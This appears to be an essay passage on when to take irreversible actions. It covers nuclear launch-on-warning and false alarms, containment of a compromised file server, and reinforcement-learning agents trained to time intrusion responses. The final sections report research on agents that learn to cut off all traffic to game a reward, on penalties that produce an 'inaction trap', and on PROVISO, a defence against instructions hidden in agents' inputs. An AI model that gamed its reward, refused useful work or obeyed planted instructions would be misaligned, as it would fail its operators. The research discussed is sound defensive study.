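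Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on all 400 US missile silos, running each kind of attack 10,000 times. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 missiles survived. When Russia used all of its deployed ballistic missiles, about 102 survived. The simulations favoured the attacker by assuming that every Russian weapon worked and that no explosion disrupted another incoming warhead. The United States would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines and hundreds more for its bombers.

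They add that a US force that launched early would waste many of its missiles. By their estimate, 300 of the 400 would be aimed at Russian nuclear forces, such as silos and missile bases. After an all-out Russian attack, those sites would be empty, so the roughly 100 surviving US missiles could cover the targets assigned to the other 100. This holds only if Russia has fired everything, because if it had kept some missiles back, more US missiles would survive but they would also have more targets.

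A second argument for prompt launch, which the simulations do not address, is that an attack could leave missiles intact but destroy the leaders and communications needed to launch them. But the fastest threat to Washington comes from submarines, and a submarine attack would leave the president almost no time to order a launch under attack. Better-protected command posts and communications would address this weakness more directly than an earlier deadline.

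Critics also argue that the extra launches under a prompt-launch policy would mainly be responses to false warnings. Montoya and Kemp reason that the United States will retaliate against a real attack anyway, and that firing sooner won't reduce the number of explosions on its soil. But if the warning is false, firing early starts a war that waiting would have avoided. This argument depends on the previous two. It is persuasive if enough missiles and commanders would survive an attack, but not if the enemy has good reason to think they wouldn't.

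Under the threshold formula, how sure the president should be before launching depends heavily on what would survive an attack. Let C be the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and L the extra harm from riding out a real attack instead of launching before impact. If L is a hundredth of C, the president should be about 99% sure before launching. In the earlier example, two independent alarms raised the probability of a real attack to only 91%.

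That calculation starts after an alarm, whereas deterrence is meant to prevent the attack. A supporter could accept the 99% threshold and still want the enemy to fear a prompt launch. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, conclude that the best level of alert depends on whether being on alert prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes accidental ones. Nobody has reliable estimates of either effect.

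A state may also get much of the deterrent effect by keeping the ability to launch promptly without planning to use it. An enemy that can't be sure the missiles will still be in their silos when its warheads arrive has some reason to hold back. This seems a better argument for keeping the option than for relying on it, although keeping it leaves some risk that a president will use it by mistake.

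### Current US and Russian policy

The United States keeps the option of launching under attack but plays down its importance. According to its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, as Montoya and Kemp quote it, the country "does not rely on a launch-under-attack policy to ensure a credible response". US forces are supposed to withstand a first attack.

The Pentagon is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026 instead of a new posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that Elbridge Colby, who is leading the review, and the head of US Strategic Command have said the declared conditions for using nuclear weapons will stay the same. The reported changes concern smaller nuclear options and less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. None concerns launch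 under attack, so the 2022 wording appears to be the latest public statement on it.

Russia's published policy has moved towards launch on warning. Its 2020 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment added a second condition, reliable data on a massive launch of air and space weapons, which Podvig takes to include aircraft and cruise missiles. Neither condition explicitly requires the incoming weapons to be nuclear.

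It isn't clear whether Russia has changed its actual procedures. Podvig suggests the wording may be meant to make attackers less certain of the response, and he sees reasons to think the basic system still lets leaders wait for explosions. But Russia has the technical ability to launch on warning. If it intends to do so, an alarm like the one in 1983 would be more dangerous today, because leaders might no longer wait for physical proof.

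### Decades without an accidental nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues assume that today's warning and launch procedures date from about 1975, which gives a record of roughly 50 years without an accidental nuclear war. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of getting through those years without one would have been about 0.5%. At 1% a year it would have been 61%, and at 0.1% a year, 95%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk, but it is little help in distinguishing 1% from 0.1%. Over the next 50 years, a 1% annual risk would mean about a 39% chance of an accidental war, and a 0.1% annual risk would mean about 5%.

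Near misses could narrow the range if researchers agreed on how near they were. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, but didn't rate how close each one came because experts disagree so much. Some think many came very close, while others think none has come very close since the Second World War.

In their risk model, Barrett and colleagues count the 1995 incident as the only known case in which leaders faced serious but false signs of attack in a calm period and chose not to fire. If every probability of launching in that situation was equally plausible beforehand, this one case gives an average estimate of one third. If Podvig is right that the leaders never reached that point, there are no such cases and the estimate is one half. Both estimates mostly reflect the starting assumption, because a single incident provides so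 little evidence.

The record also comes mainly from calm periods. US forces spent 30 days on high alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but that was before the present system existed. Podvig thinks operators have dismissed false alarms partly because they didn't expect an attack and partly because they didn't trust their equipment. In a crisis they would be more likely to expect an attack, and as the equipment improves they may come to trust it even when it is wrong.

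No real attack has tested these systems, so the record doesn't show how often they would miss one. The missile units that ignored a mistaken alert order in the 1970s were right to do so, but they might have been just as slow to obey a real one.

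## Buying time with measures that can be undone

A government can reduce how much it would lose by waiting for an incoming missile to land, even though it can't slow the missile down. The agent guarding the file server can also reduce what it would lose by waiting. So far it has chosen only between wiping the server and watching it, and both options are poor when the hazard is high. If a hostile party has an even chance of attacking during the watch, the average loss from watching is 6.4 + 36 × 0.5 = 24.4. The loss from wiping at once is 24, so the agent should wipe a server that is probably harmless to reduce its average loss by only 0.4.

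Suppose the agent can also block the server from connecting to other machines while it watches. It can still count the connection attempts it blocks, so its signal is as good as before. The block delays work, a loss of 3 no matter who is using the server, and cuts the hazard from 0.5 to 0.1.

| Choice | Loss from attacks and wrongful wipes | Cost of the block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 24.4 | 0 | 24.4 |
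| Wipe now | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Block and watch | 10 | 3 | 13 |

Blocking and watching is now by far the best choice, and this doesn't depend on exact numbers. The block would be worth using at any cost below 14. At a cost of 3, it would be worth using if it cut the hazard to about 0.4 or lower. A step that left the hazard at 0.5 but halved the damage from an attack during the watch would also help, bringing the total to 17.4.

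The block is less useful if the evidence arrives slowly, because losses from the block and from the remaining hazard both accumulate. The total would be about 19.2 if the signal took two periods and 25.2 if it took three, in which case the agent should wipe the server immediately instead of blocking. The agent should therefore know what evidence it is waiting for before it imposes a block.

### Limiting what the adversary can reach

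The most familiar containment steps restrict the adversary's movements. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out a standard procedure for federal agencies. According to SecurityWeek, the containment phase includes isolating machines and parts of the network, closing ports, blocking unauthorised access, and changing passwords and encryption keys. Teams with enough skill may also monitor the intruder.

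Some of these steps are easier to undo than others. An administrator can remove a firewall rule in seconds, but changing an encryption key may break every program that still uses the old one.

Containment can also cut off the evidence, because an agent that unplugs the server may stop the intruder from doing anything suspicious. If a containment step carries a loss of 3 and leaves a hazard of 0.1, the signal must still detect about 59% of hostile parties for watching to be better than wiping. To keep gathering evidence, the defender can redirect the intruder to a "sandbox", an isolated system where the defender can watch safely. Freshfields' *Take action in response*, a law firm's guide to cyber incidents, recommends taking technical and legal advice on whether to do this before stopping an attack.

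### Preparing the final action without taking it

A defender can also prepare its irreversible response and then wait. This is especially valuable for nuclear missiles because, as NTI points out, nobody can recall one after launch.

Soviet planners separated the two steps with what analysts call the preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order. After an alarm, the General Staff would set up a conference call, which Podvig believes had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send the preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order and probably released some safety locks. They would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and could still decide not to retaliate.

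The command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central post. This meant a surprise attack on Moscow would not have prevented retaliation, so the leaders had less reason to hurry. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed making the reserve post's response automatic during a crisis and telling the adversary about it. Podvig finds that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated this way.

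Some of the evidence for the rule about waiting comes from Gennady Khromov, an official who worked on Soviet strategic weapons from the 1960s. He wrote in the margins of a book that leaders could order a launch during an attack only after the first explosions. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019) published a translation of these notes. Khromov was well placed to know, but his notes, too, describe only the intended procedure.

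The preliminary command may have been harder to undo than it looks. Leaders who had delegated authority to a reserve post could withdraw it only while they could reach that post, and losing contact was one of the conditions for using that authority.

For the file server, preparation might mean loading the wipe command and getting a manager on the phone. Suppose that an agent that hasn't prepared during the watch needs an extra period to do this after a positive signal, and that the hazard in that period is 0.1. Attacks in that period would add 0.324 × 0.1 × 100 = 3.24 to the average loss, so preparing during the watch is worthwhile if it adds less than that to the average loss.

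The agent could also copy the server's disk before wiping it. If this cut the loss from a wrongful wipe from 40 to 10, wiping at once would have an expected loss of 6, compared with 8.2 for watching, even at a hazard of 0.1. A good copy can therefore remove the reason to wait, because it makes the wipe much easier to reverse.

### Surviving the first blow

A defender that can withstand an attack has less need to act quickly. Podvig (2021) translated an undated Soviet note, probably from around 1990, about the country's 267 mobile missiles. Normally only about 20% of their regiments were away from base. The planners still expected these missiles to hit up to 80 targets in the United States after the Soviet Union had absorbed an attack. Podvig suggests this figure assumed that three rail missiles with ten warheads each and about 50 road missiles with one each would survive.

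In later work, Podvig estimated that planners expected about 15% of mobile launchers to survive. Because they had already accepted losing the rest, they had little reason to launch early to save them. The note sets a goal of 200 targets, but Podvig considers this arbitrary and doubts that hitting 200 would deter an attack any better than hitting 80.

This kind of safety can weaken over time. The note raises the concern that satellites would find mobile missiles too easily by about the year 2000, and it proposes silos able to withstand 50 times as much pressure as existing ones. It also considers halving the number of patrols because of the risk of accidents and sabotage. A defender that relies on surviving an attack therefore has to keep checking that it still would.

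A company's equivalent is a set of tested backups that an intruder can't reach. Suppose these reduce the loss from an attack from 100 to 30, with the remaining 30 coming from stolen data. Even at a hazard of 0.5 and without a block, the average loss from watching falls from 24.4 to 9, while the loss from wiping at once stays at 24. Wiping would be the wrong choice even if a hostile party were certain to attack immediately, because the average loss from never acting would be only 12.

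### How much is extra time worth?

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate how much the United States and Russia would benefit from more time. In their model, an accidental war starts only if a false alarm reaches national leaders and they decide to launch in response. In calm periods, only alarms that look serious from the start can reach the leaders, but in a crisis a minor alarm can too if staff haven't explained it by the time a launch decision is due.

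If false alarms take an average of y minutes to resolve, the chance that one is still unresolved after a decision time of w minutes is

exp(−w / y).

Barrett and colleagues think y is most likely 3.5 minutes and at most 6. The table applies the formula to their best guesses for w under launch on warning, the posture they assume for a crisis.

| Apparent attack | Decision time w | Unresolved if y = 3.5 | Unresolved if y = 6 |
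|---|---|---|---|
| On Russia, from a submarine | 0 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| On the United States, from a submarine | 3.25 minutes | 40% | 58% |
| On Russia, from land | 16 minutes | 1% | 7% |
| On the United States, from land | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% | 3% |

At the average US rate for 1977 to 1983, there would be about 12 minor alarms in a 30-day crisis. If y were 3.5 and every alarm looked like a submarine attack on the United States, staff would run out of time to resolve four or five of them. If every alarm looked like an attack from Russian silos, the expected number of unresolved alarms would be about 0.04. An unresolved alarm would not necessarily lead to a launch.

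The formula assumes that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is as likely to end in the next minute as a new one. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have little data to support this. If nine alarms in ten instead took 2 minutes on average to resolve and the rest averaged 17, the overall average would still be 3.5 minutes, but 3% would remain unresolved after 20.25 minutes, ten times as many as in the table. Extra time helps less if a few faults are very hard to diagnose.

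Barrett and colleagues consider two ways to reduce the risk. Each country could keep its missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. Or each could lower its alert level half the time, on the assumption that it would never launch in response to a false alarm during those periods. The table gives the median estimates of the annual risk of accidental war.

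| Policy | If leaders might launch in calm periods too | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One side keeps its submarines far away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both sides keep their submarines far away | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One side lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both sides lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

In the model, moving the submarines helps only with minor alarms that staff can't resolve during a crisis. It therefore makes a bigger proportional difference if leaders would launch only in a crisis.

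The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the first figure in the table runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, or from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 14. The false-alarm rates are US figures from 1977 to 1983. The model assumes that the chance of leaders in a crisis launching after a serious false alarm is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. It also assumes that Russia's procedures resemble the American ones. If Russia would wait for explosions before launching, as Podvig thinks the Soviet Union would have, the model overstates the Russian share of the risk.

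Comparing the policies is more useful than looking at any single figure, because many of these errors affect every row. But the benefit of lowered alerts comes almost directly from the assumption that they prevent launches. James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, support a more lasting change. They argue that reducing the readiness of nuclear forces in phases would give leaders a safer margin of time (Cartwright and Dvorkin, 2015).

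Moving submarines helps only if the other side believes they have gone. Their departure is hard to verify, and a country could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack. Part-time alerts, by contrast, are safe only if the other side can't tell when the alert level is low, so Barrett and colleagues suggest having a team regularly try to detect the changes.

### How these measures fail

An adversary may mistake defensive preparations for the start of an attack. In a crisis, all the Soviet mobile missiles would have left their bases, which would have made them safer but might also have looked like preparation for a first strike. Barrett describes how Soviet leaders briefly misread Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, as cover for a nuclear attack, though historians dispute how seriously they took it. Reversing a safety measure can be just as alarming. If submarines that had stayed away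 from an adversary's coast for years sailed back towards it during a crisis, the adversary would have good reason to fear an attack.

Containment can alert an intruder who hasn't yet decided to attack. Officials quoted by TechTarget warn that hasty action may lead intruders to hide their tracks or do more damage, "like detonating ransomware". In the example, if an intruder who notices the block will attack before it takes effect, blocking and watching is better than wiping only when the chance of the intruder noticing is below about 34%. Freshfields also warns that some attacks do extra damage when contained. For instance, an intruder might set its software to start encrypting files as soon as it loses its connection.

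The order of the steps matters too. If the agent changes one stolen password while the intruder holds another, it warns the intruder without removing them. *Eviction Strategies Tool Released*, a 2025 announcement from CISA, describes a free tool that matches countermeasures to an intruder's methods and builds them into a plan. When the tool launched, MeriTalk quoted a statement that organisations had struggled for years to choose the right steps and put them in order.

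A step meant to be reversible may also turn out to be permanent. If a block has a 10% chance of causing a lasting loss of 40, its average loss is 7 instead of 3. This risk matters because an agent will use a step it believes to be harmless far more often than it would wipe a server.

Even a measure that works as intended can increase some other risk. Barrett and colleagues say in their summary of the model that they would want to study the effects on deliberate war before recommending either policy. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* says more broadly that analysts often don't know whether a proposed measure would help or do harm.

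### Testing whether a step is reversible

A defender should run these checks before an emergency:

1. Undo the step on a realistic copy of the system, and time it. A block that takes a day to lift costs a day's work whenever the suspicion is wrong.
2. Confirm that someone can still undo the step while it is in force. An agent that disconnects a server may also cut off its own access.
3. Find out what other people and programs might do in the meantime. In Waghmare and Sufi's database experiment, the undo destroyed a row that someone else had added.
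4. Save anything the step would erase, such as the contents of the server's memory, which may show what the intruder has done.
5. Work out what the adversary would notice, and what it could still do at that point.
6. Set a time limit, and decide what happens when it runs out. If the agent will wipe the server by default, the block only postpones the wipe, and a lost message could trigger it.
7. Record every failed attempt to undo the step, and include those losses in its cost.

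If a step fails either of the first two checks, the agent should treat it as irreversible and calculate its action threshold. For example, if changing a key by mistake would cause a permanent loss of 15, and changing it in time would prevent a loss of 100, the threshold is 15 / (15 + 100), or about 0.13.

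## Training an agent to time its response

The running example can be solved by hand because it has one signal with known error rates. On a real network, nobody knows in advance how many alerts an intrusion will cause, and the defender may have several responses to time. An agent can instead learn its timing through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different behaviour over many practice episodes and gradually favours whatever earns the most reward. Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology have done this for network intrusions, treating the response as a stopping problem.

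### A hidden intruder and three responses

In Hammar and Stadler's 2022 model, time passes in steps of 30 seconds. An intrusion has a 1% chance of beginning in each step, so it starts after about 50 minutes on average. The defender sees only the numbers of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts in each step.

From these counts, the defender keeps a running probability, b, that an intrusion is under way. At each step, b first rises slightly, because an intrusion may just have started, and then moves with the new evidence:

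new odds = [b + 0.01 × (1 − b)] / [0.99 × (1 − b)] × likelihood ratio.

If b is 10%, it rises to about 52% after counts that are nine times as likely during an intrusion as without one, and falls to about 1.3% if that ratio is reversed.

The defender can make up to three responses, in a fixed order. It first revokes all user certificates, which recovers stolen accounts, then blocks the addresses its detection system has flagged, and finally blocks all incoming traffic. At each step it decides only whether to make the next response or wait. An operator could undo the last response, but in the model it is final because the episode ends there and the defender receives no further reward.

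### What the rewards imply

The defender earns 1 for each step in which it continues the service. It loses 10 / L for each step in which it lets an intrusion continue, where L is the number of responses needed to stop the attacker. It earns 50 / (4l) for responding during an intrusion, where l is the number of responses it has left, and nothing for responding when there is no intrusion.

With a single response, continuing is worth 1 on a quiet network and −9 during an intrusion, while responding is worth 0 and 12.5. Judged on one step alone, the defender should respond whenever b is above about 4%. But a response also ends the service that the defender would have gone on to provide. A defender that always knew the truth would earn 112.5 on average from a quiet network, made up of 100 for service and 12.5 for the eventual response. A false response therefore loses about 112.5, whereas a step's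 delay in a real intrusion loses only 9. If the next reading were certain to reveal the truth, the defender should respond immediately only when b is above

112.5 / (112.5 + 9) ≈ 0.93.

This is the action threshold formula again, with the loss from one step's delay in place of the loss from a successful attack. Real alerts are less informative, so waiting is less useful and the threshold is lower. A patient defender still does best under these rewards, which a designer could easily miss by looking only at the bonus of 50 and the penalty of 10.

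### Why thresholds are enough

Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy is to respond once b reaches a threshold. With one response left, the expected reward from responding rises in a straight line as b rises. The best expected reward any policy can achieve is a convex curve, meaning one that never bends downwards, and it never falls below that line. Responding is optimal where the curve touches the line, which can happen only over one unbroken range of b. The defender should respond when b is 1, so this range runs from the threshold to 1.

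When the defender has several responses, each has its own threshold, and the last has the highest. The defender will revoke certificates on weaker evidence than it needs to block the gateway, because it still has other responses left after an early one. This part of the proof assumes that higher alert counts are stronger evidence of an intrusion than lower ones. That assumption was reasonable for the measured data, but it could fail if an intruder switched off part of the logging, which would make very low counts suspicious too. The designers would then have to rank readings by how suspicious they were rather than by size.

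The result makes learning much easier because the agent has to find at most three numbers instead of a separate decision for every possible history of alerts.

### Learning the thresholds

The learning algorithm starts with random thresholds. It nudges each one up or down at random, runs a simulated episode, and runs another with all the nudges reversed. It then moves the thresholds towards whichever set earned more reward. Each update needs only two episodes, regardless of the number of thresholds.

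During training, the thresholds are slightly soft, so that small changes to them have a visible effect. With a threshold of 0.5, the defender responds with a probability of about 2% when b is 0.45 and 98% when b is 0.55. The algorithm may settle on thresholds that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so Hammar and Stadler ran it from several starting points.

For realism, the simulations were based on alerts recorded from a virtual copy of a 31-component network. The recording covered 21,000 steps, or about a week, during which three scripted attackers took turns breaking in.

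| Attacker | Main methods | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Noisy scans, password guessing | 1 |
| Experienced | Quieter scans, password guessing, software flaws | 2 |
| Expert | Quieter scans, software flaws only | 3 |

After 10,000 training episodes, the agent stopped nearly every intrusion and rarely responded before one had begun. It did almost as well as a defender that knew exactly when the intrusion would start. It did much better than defenders that responded to every alert or followed the recommendations of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. It also beat Shiryaev's change-detection rule, which used the same threshold of 0.75 for every response.

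The agent responded too early more often against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts looked much like ordinary traffic. Each evaluation included 500 episodes in simulation but only five on the virtual network, so the network tests could easily have missed a rare failure.

### An attacker that learns too

These attackers never changed their behaviour in response to the defender. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) lets the attacker choose when to start and when to withdraw. This attacker sees everything the defender sees, including the alerts, and knows which responses the defender has already used. The defender now has seven responses, including four that drop traffic associated with different grades of alert.

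The attacker and the defender learn by playing against each other. In each round, each learns the best reply to the other's average behaviour so far. After enough rounds, neither can gain much by changing its policy alone. The attacker learns to start when the defender is unlikely to respond and to withdraw when a response becomes likely. The defender's policy is partly random, which prevents the attacker from waiting until exactly the last safe moment.

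The defender does worst when it thinks there is about a 25% chance of an intrusion. It is then too unsure to respond firmly but has good reason to worry. When it is certain of an intrusion, the attacker's best move is to leave.

The fixed defences did worse as the attacker learned, while the trained defender improved. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the trained defender and three against Snort. They lasted almost no time against a defender that responded to every alert, but only because it had usually taken all its responses before an intrusion began, which cut off nearly all traffic. An agent rewarded only for keeping intrusions short could also learn to cut off traffic this way.

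However, the attacker adapts only its timing. Once inside, it chooses commands at random from a fixed list, so it never learns to spread out its logins or set off false alarms on purpose.

### From a virtual network to a live one

Training on a live network is impractical because the agent would need thousands of attempts and each mistake could disrupt the business. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, describes the gap between theory and operational performance as the main challenge in automating responses. Earlier systems with mathematical guarantees had been shown to work only in theory or in simulation.

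*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) presents a platform meant to narrow this gap. The agent trains in a simulation and is then tested in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network with the same software and configuration. An attack that takes minutes in the twin takes milliseconds in the simulation. Hammar tested the method on six problems, including when to block traffic, when to rebuild a compromised server, and how to divide a network. The trained agents did only slightly worse in the twin than in simulation and clearly beat fixed rules, such as blocking traffic once the probability of an intrusion passes 0.75.

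Neither the 2023 study nor the 2026 one tested its agents on a live network, partly for safety reasons. The small measured gap is therefore between a simulation and a copy of a network, and the gap between the copy and a working network could be much larger. The scripted attacks include exploits of flaws catalogued between 2010 and 2017, and developers have had years to update detection software to recognise them. An intruder with a new method might cause far fewer alerts.

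A company could learn more by running a trained agent on live alerts without letting it act. The company would soon know how often the agent would have disrupted harmless users, but it would learn much less about missed attacks, which are rare, or about how intruders would react to the agent's responses.

### Designing the practice episodes

To train an agent for the file server, a designer should start with the losses from both errors, which are 100 for an attack and 40 for a wrongful wipe in the running example. Adding a bonus for catching intruders changes the policy. A bonus of 50 would lower the action threshold from 0.286 to 40 / 190, or about 0.21.

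The hazard and the clues to it should vary between training episodes. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 in half of the episodes and 0.7 in the other half. The loss from watching is 10 in the first half and 31.6 in the second, compared with 24 for wiping at once. An agent that can't tell the two apart should always watch, for an average loss of 20.8. If the agent can detect that an intruder has reached the backup controls, and this reliably indicates the higher hazard, it can wipe at once in those episodes and watch in the rest, which reduces the average loss to 17. An agent trained only at a hazard of 0.1 would have no reason to learn what the clue means. The quality of the signal should also vary, so that the agent learns how much to trust a quiet reading.

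The episodes also need harmless events that look like attacks. Hammar's thesis shows that alerts on the virtual network rise and fall with the number of clients, so an agent trained only on quiet mornings could mistake a busy one for an intrusion. The episodes should also include faulty backup jobs, sometimes at the same time as a real intruder. If the two never overlap, the agent may learn to ignore every burst of logins for which it finds a scheduled job.

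Training usually includes a much higher proportion of attacks than real life, because an agent would learn little from long periods without one. But this can make the agent overestimate how likely an attack is. If half of its practice episodes are hostile, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 implies a 90% probability of hostility. If only 1% of real cases are hostile, the same evidence implies about 8%, well below the action threshold. The designer should give the agent the real rate separately or correct its probabilities before it goes into use.

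Some of the simulated intruders should spread out their logins, edit the backup schedule, or attack when they notice a check. Others should try to provoke the agent into wiping a healthy server. Training should keep earlier attackers as it adds new ones, as Hammar and Stadler's method does by training against the average of past behaviour. An agent trained only against the latest tactic may forget how to handle older ones.

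#### Rewarding judgement instead of luck

In the running example, an agent that wipes the server immediately will turn out to be right 40% of the time, even though watching was the better choice. Over enough episodes, rewards based on outcomes will favour watching, but small improvements take many episodes to detect. About 23 episodes of each policy would usually be enough to show that one look is better than none, but it would take about 9,000 of each to show that an optional second look reduces the average loss from 10 to about 9.2.

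A simulation allows a faster method, because the designer knows how often each kind of evidence occurs and can calculate the probability of hostility at every point. After a positive signal, that probability is about 0.84, so the designer should score wiping the server as a loss of about 6 and leaving it alone as a loss of about 84, whether or not the party in that episode is hostile. To score a decision to keep watching, the designer can restart the episode from that point many times, each time making the party hostile with probability 0.84.

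The score should also account for what the agent could easily have found out. If the agent wiped the server without checking the backup schedule, its ignorance should not excuse the mistake. The designer can score the decision not to check the schedule as well as the decision to wipe the server.

### Penalties that teach an agent to do nothing

An older line of research tried to make agents cautious in general, without an adversary in mind. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe two influential methods. Relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, penalises actions that leave the agent less able to reach other states of the world. Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2020, gives the agent a set of side goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue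 them:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / scale.

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still get from side goal i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale makes the penalty comparable across situations. Wiping a server would change Qᵢ for any side goal that depends on its files.

Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero in this formula. That makes sense for a robot tidying a room, but a defender that does nothing may let an attack succeed. Suppose the agent receives a fixed penalty k for any wipe. Its action threshold becomes (40 + k) / 140, which is about 0.71 when k is 60. When k is 100, the threshold reaches 1, and the agent has no reason to wipe the server even if it is certain of an attack.

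The formula also penalises changes in either direction. If an attack is about to destroy the files, stopping it preserves options that would vanish if the agent did nothing, so the formula can penalise the agent for successfully defending the server.

Changing the point of comparison solves only part of the problem. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that comparing the world with its starting state would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal to measure an agent against one that always hands the decision to a person. That seems a better standard for a defender, as long as the person can answer before the attack.

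An agent can also get stuck even when it isn't penalized for side effects. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes robots that keep comparing two almost equal options because committing to either carries a small penalty. Waiting a moment longer always looks slightly better, so they never move. A defender will probably avoid this if its reward subtracts the expected loss from attacks during each wait.

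#### Keeping caution without paralysis

*Learning to Undo* (2025) bases the penalty for each action on an estimate of how reversible it is, rather than using a single penalty for acting. Fully reversible actions have no penalty. The method also lets the agent return to an earlier state after a poor result, which helps during practice but not after a real wipe.

Overman and Bayati adjust the penalty's strength, λ, as the agent works. After each decision, they add η × (loss − α) to λ, where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the acceptable average loss, and η sets the size of the change. If α is 0.05, one complete failure increases caution as much as 19 decisions with no loss reduce it. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, harmful actions occurred at close to the chosen rate.

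The guarantee assumes that a sufficiently cautious agent will stop causing losses. But a defender's losses include missed attacks, which may become more common as the agent grows more cautious. If a missed attack increased λ, the agent would be even less likely to respond next time. The rule could limit wrongful wipes alone, but the designer would need a separate way to limit missed attacks.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, train language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and separate penalties for specific bad actions, such as running a destructive command or acting before a required check. They found that an agent trained on penalties alone never completed its task, a failure they call the "inaction trap". They recommend four rules:

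- Penalise particular actions that a program can detect, never a lack of progress.
- Keep the reward for completing the task as the main incentive.
- Pair each penalty with credit for the correct alternative.
- Make sure the agent can find that alternative early in training, and that it can't easily earn the credit by cheating.

In a test that involved typing computer commands, the penalties reduced harmful actions per episode from 3.7 to 0.7, while productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. But the agent completed only about one task in ten with or without the penalties, so the test doesn't show whether they would hold back a more capable agent. On simpler tasks, the agents kept a high success rate and broke almost no rules.

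This approach could teach an agent to look at the backup schedule before wiping a server, because a program can verify whether it did. It is less suited to teaching how long to watch, because that depends on the evidence and the hazard. A required check should be quick, so that it doesn't do more harm than good when the hazard is high.

Penalties for wasted effort can also discourage useful watching. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises any action that returns something the agent has already seen. This teaches agents to stop repeating failed commands, but a defender may need to see the same normal reading several times, because each repetition can be new evidence that the server is healthy.

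### Adding evidence and a final check

Designers can also change the steps a language-model agent takes before it commits to an action. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) argue that an agent should first judge whether its evidence is good enough for the decision. If it isn't, the agent can find missing evidence, rearrange what it has, or do something to prompt a revealing response. For the file server, the agent might read the backup schedule, sort the logins by account, or pause the backup job for a minute.

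Their rule for choosing between these steps is the one the running example used for watching. The agent takes the step with the highest net value, and commits at once if no step has positive net value. The paper presents an argument but no experiments, and Liu and colleagues write that none of the systems they discuss yet both chooses among all three kinds of step and justifies when to stop. They also note that the agent can only choose steps its designers made available. For example, an agent that can only search the logs can't pause the backup job, even if that would be useful.

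*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a check between an agent's choice of action and its execution. A small trained controller compares the proposed action with an alternative, such as refusing or following a different plan. It tracks whether each piece of information came from the user and the system's operator or from something the agent read along the way. For example, if an invoice contains an instruction to pay a stranger, the controller can accept the amount on the invoice but reject the recipient.

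In a test of individual tool calls, the controller missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. In another test, attackers hid instructions in the material that agents read. They achieved their goal in 0.28% of attempts against the controller, compared with 3.46% against the defence that came closest to it in tasks completed under attack. The agent also completed slightly more of its work with the controller than with that defence. The controller was weaker at detecting malicious add-ons and missed about 17% of them. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each test and did not try attacks designed to defeat it.

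If an intruder planted an instruction in the logs to wipe a healthy server, tracking sources would keep that instruction from authorizing the agent to do so. But the evidence that a wipe is necessary also comes from the logs, so the controller would still have to judge whether an intruder had altered them.

A final check also takes time. After a positive signal in the running example, wiping the server has an expected loss of about 6. Checking for another whole period at a hazard of 0.1 would add about 8 in expected loss from attacks, so even a perfect check would not be worthwhile. A check that took a tenth of a period would add only about 0.8 and could easily be worthwhile. This delay is a drawback of trying commands on a digital twin first, as the system in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* does, unless the twin is ready before the emergency.

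Neither Li and Shi nor Yan and colleagues report training a language model to time an irreversible response against an adversary that reacts to it. *STAIR* (2026), an incident-response agent with 33 tools, comes closer to those conditions. In an environment with ongoing attacks and harmless activity, it incurred about 29% lower total penalties than Claude Code using the same underlying model. Those penalties cover the whole response, so they don't separately measure whether the agent chose the right moment to act.

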